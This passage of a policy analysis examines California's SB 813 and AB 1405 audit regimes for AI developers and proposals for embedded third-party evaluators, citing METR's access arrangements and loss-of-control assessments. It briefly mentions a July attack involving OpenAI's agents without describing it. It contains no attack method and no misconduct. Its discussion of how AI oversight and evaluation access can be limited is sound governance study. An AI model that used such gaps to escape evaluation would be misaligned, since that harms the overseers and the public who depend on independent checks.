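The Act's security rules could lead auditors to use the developer's model. Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, but the developer can require them to read it on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor that can't take the records away can't analyse them on its own computers, so the developer's model may be the only one available unless the developer lets the auditor bring in an open-weight model.

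The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish the audit report and send it to the authorities, and may first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, can request access to the report but receives a redacted version. Annual audits are also slow to catch new faults.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls California's SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework", but no developer has to use it. The law lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must list the technologies and methods they plan to use, so the state could find out which AI models they rely on. Engineers from competing AI companies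 will join safety experts on the working groups that advise on the criteria.

An audit under SB 813 is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't decide the case. It therefore protects a company less than the strongest safe harbour that O'Keefe and Frazier consider.

AB 1405 does more about evidence. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with Californian law must first register. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and to keep their documentation for ten years. They may not audit their own work, and anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the company in the past 12 months may not take part.

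These rules don't explicitly cover an auditor that rents its tool from the company it audits. AB 1405 prohibits business relationships that impair an auditor's independence, and this arrangement might count as one. The state agency can adopt further professional standards without waiting for a court to decide. It could require auditors to name the models they use and who supplies them, without a new statute.

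Registration does little to screen auditors. They submit information about their services and procedures but don't take an examination, and the state declares that it doesn't endorse them. The scheme may still be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could exclude the small firms that would make the market more diverse.

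### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who already work inside a company could act much sooner than an annual auditor. An evaluator with standing permission to read the logs could have started investigating the July attack on the day OpenAI identified its agents, without waiting for an agreement.

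METR's work with developers is the closest precedent. METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise from August to October 2026. Developers have therefore voluntarily given outsiders more access, at least for a time.

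AI companies can also narrow an evaluator's access after granting it. METR acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR took no payment for the July inquiry, but losing this support could still hurt its other work. METR had more freedom in June 2025, when it evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Both publish model weights, so an evaluator doesn't need their permission.

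Embedded evaluators would score at most 2 for the controller as long as the developer can end the arrangement. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer some of these doubts by publishing the contracts, including the terms on who can dismiss the evaluators, which records the evaluators may copy and whether they must use the company's own model.
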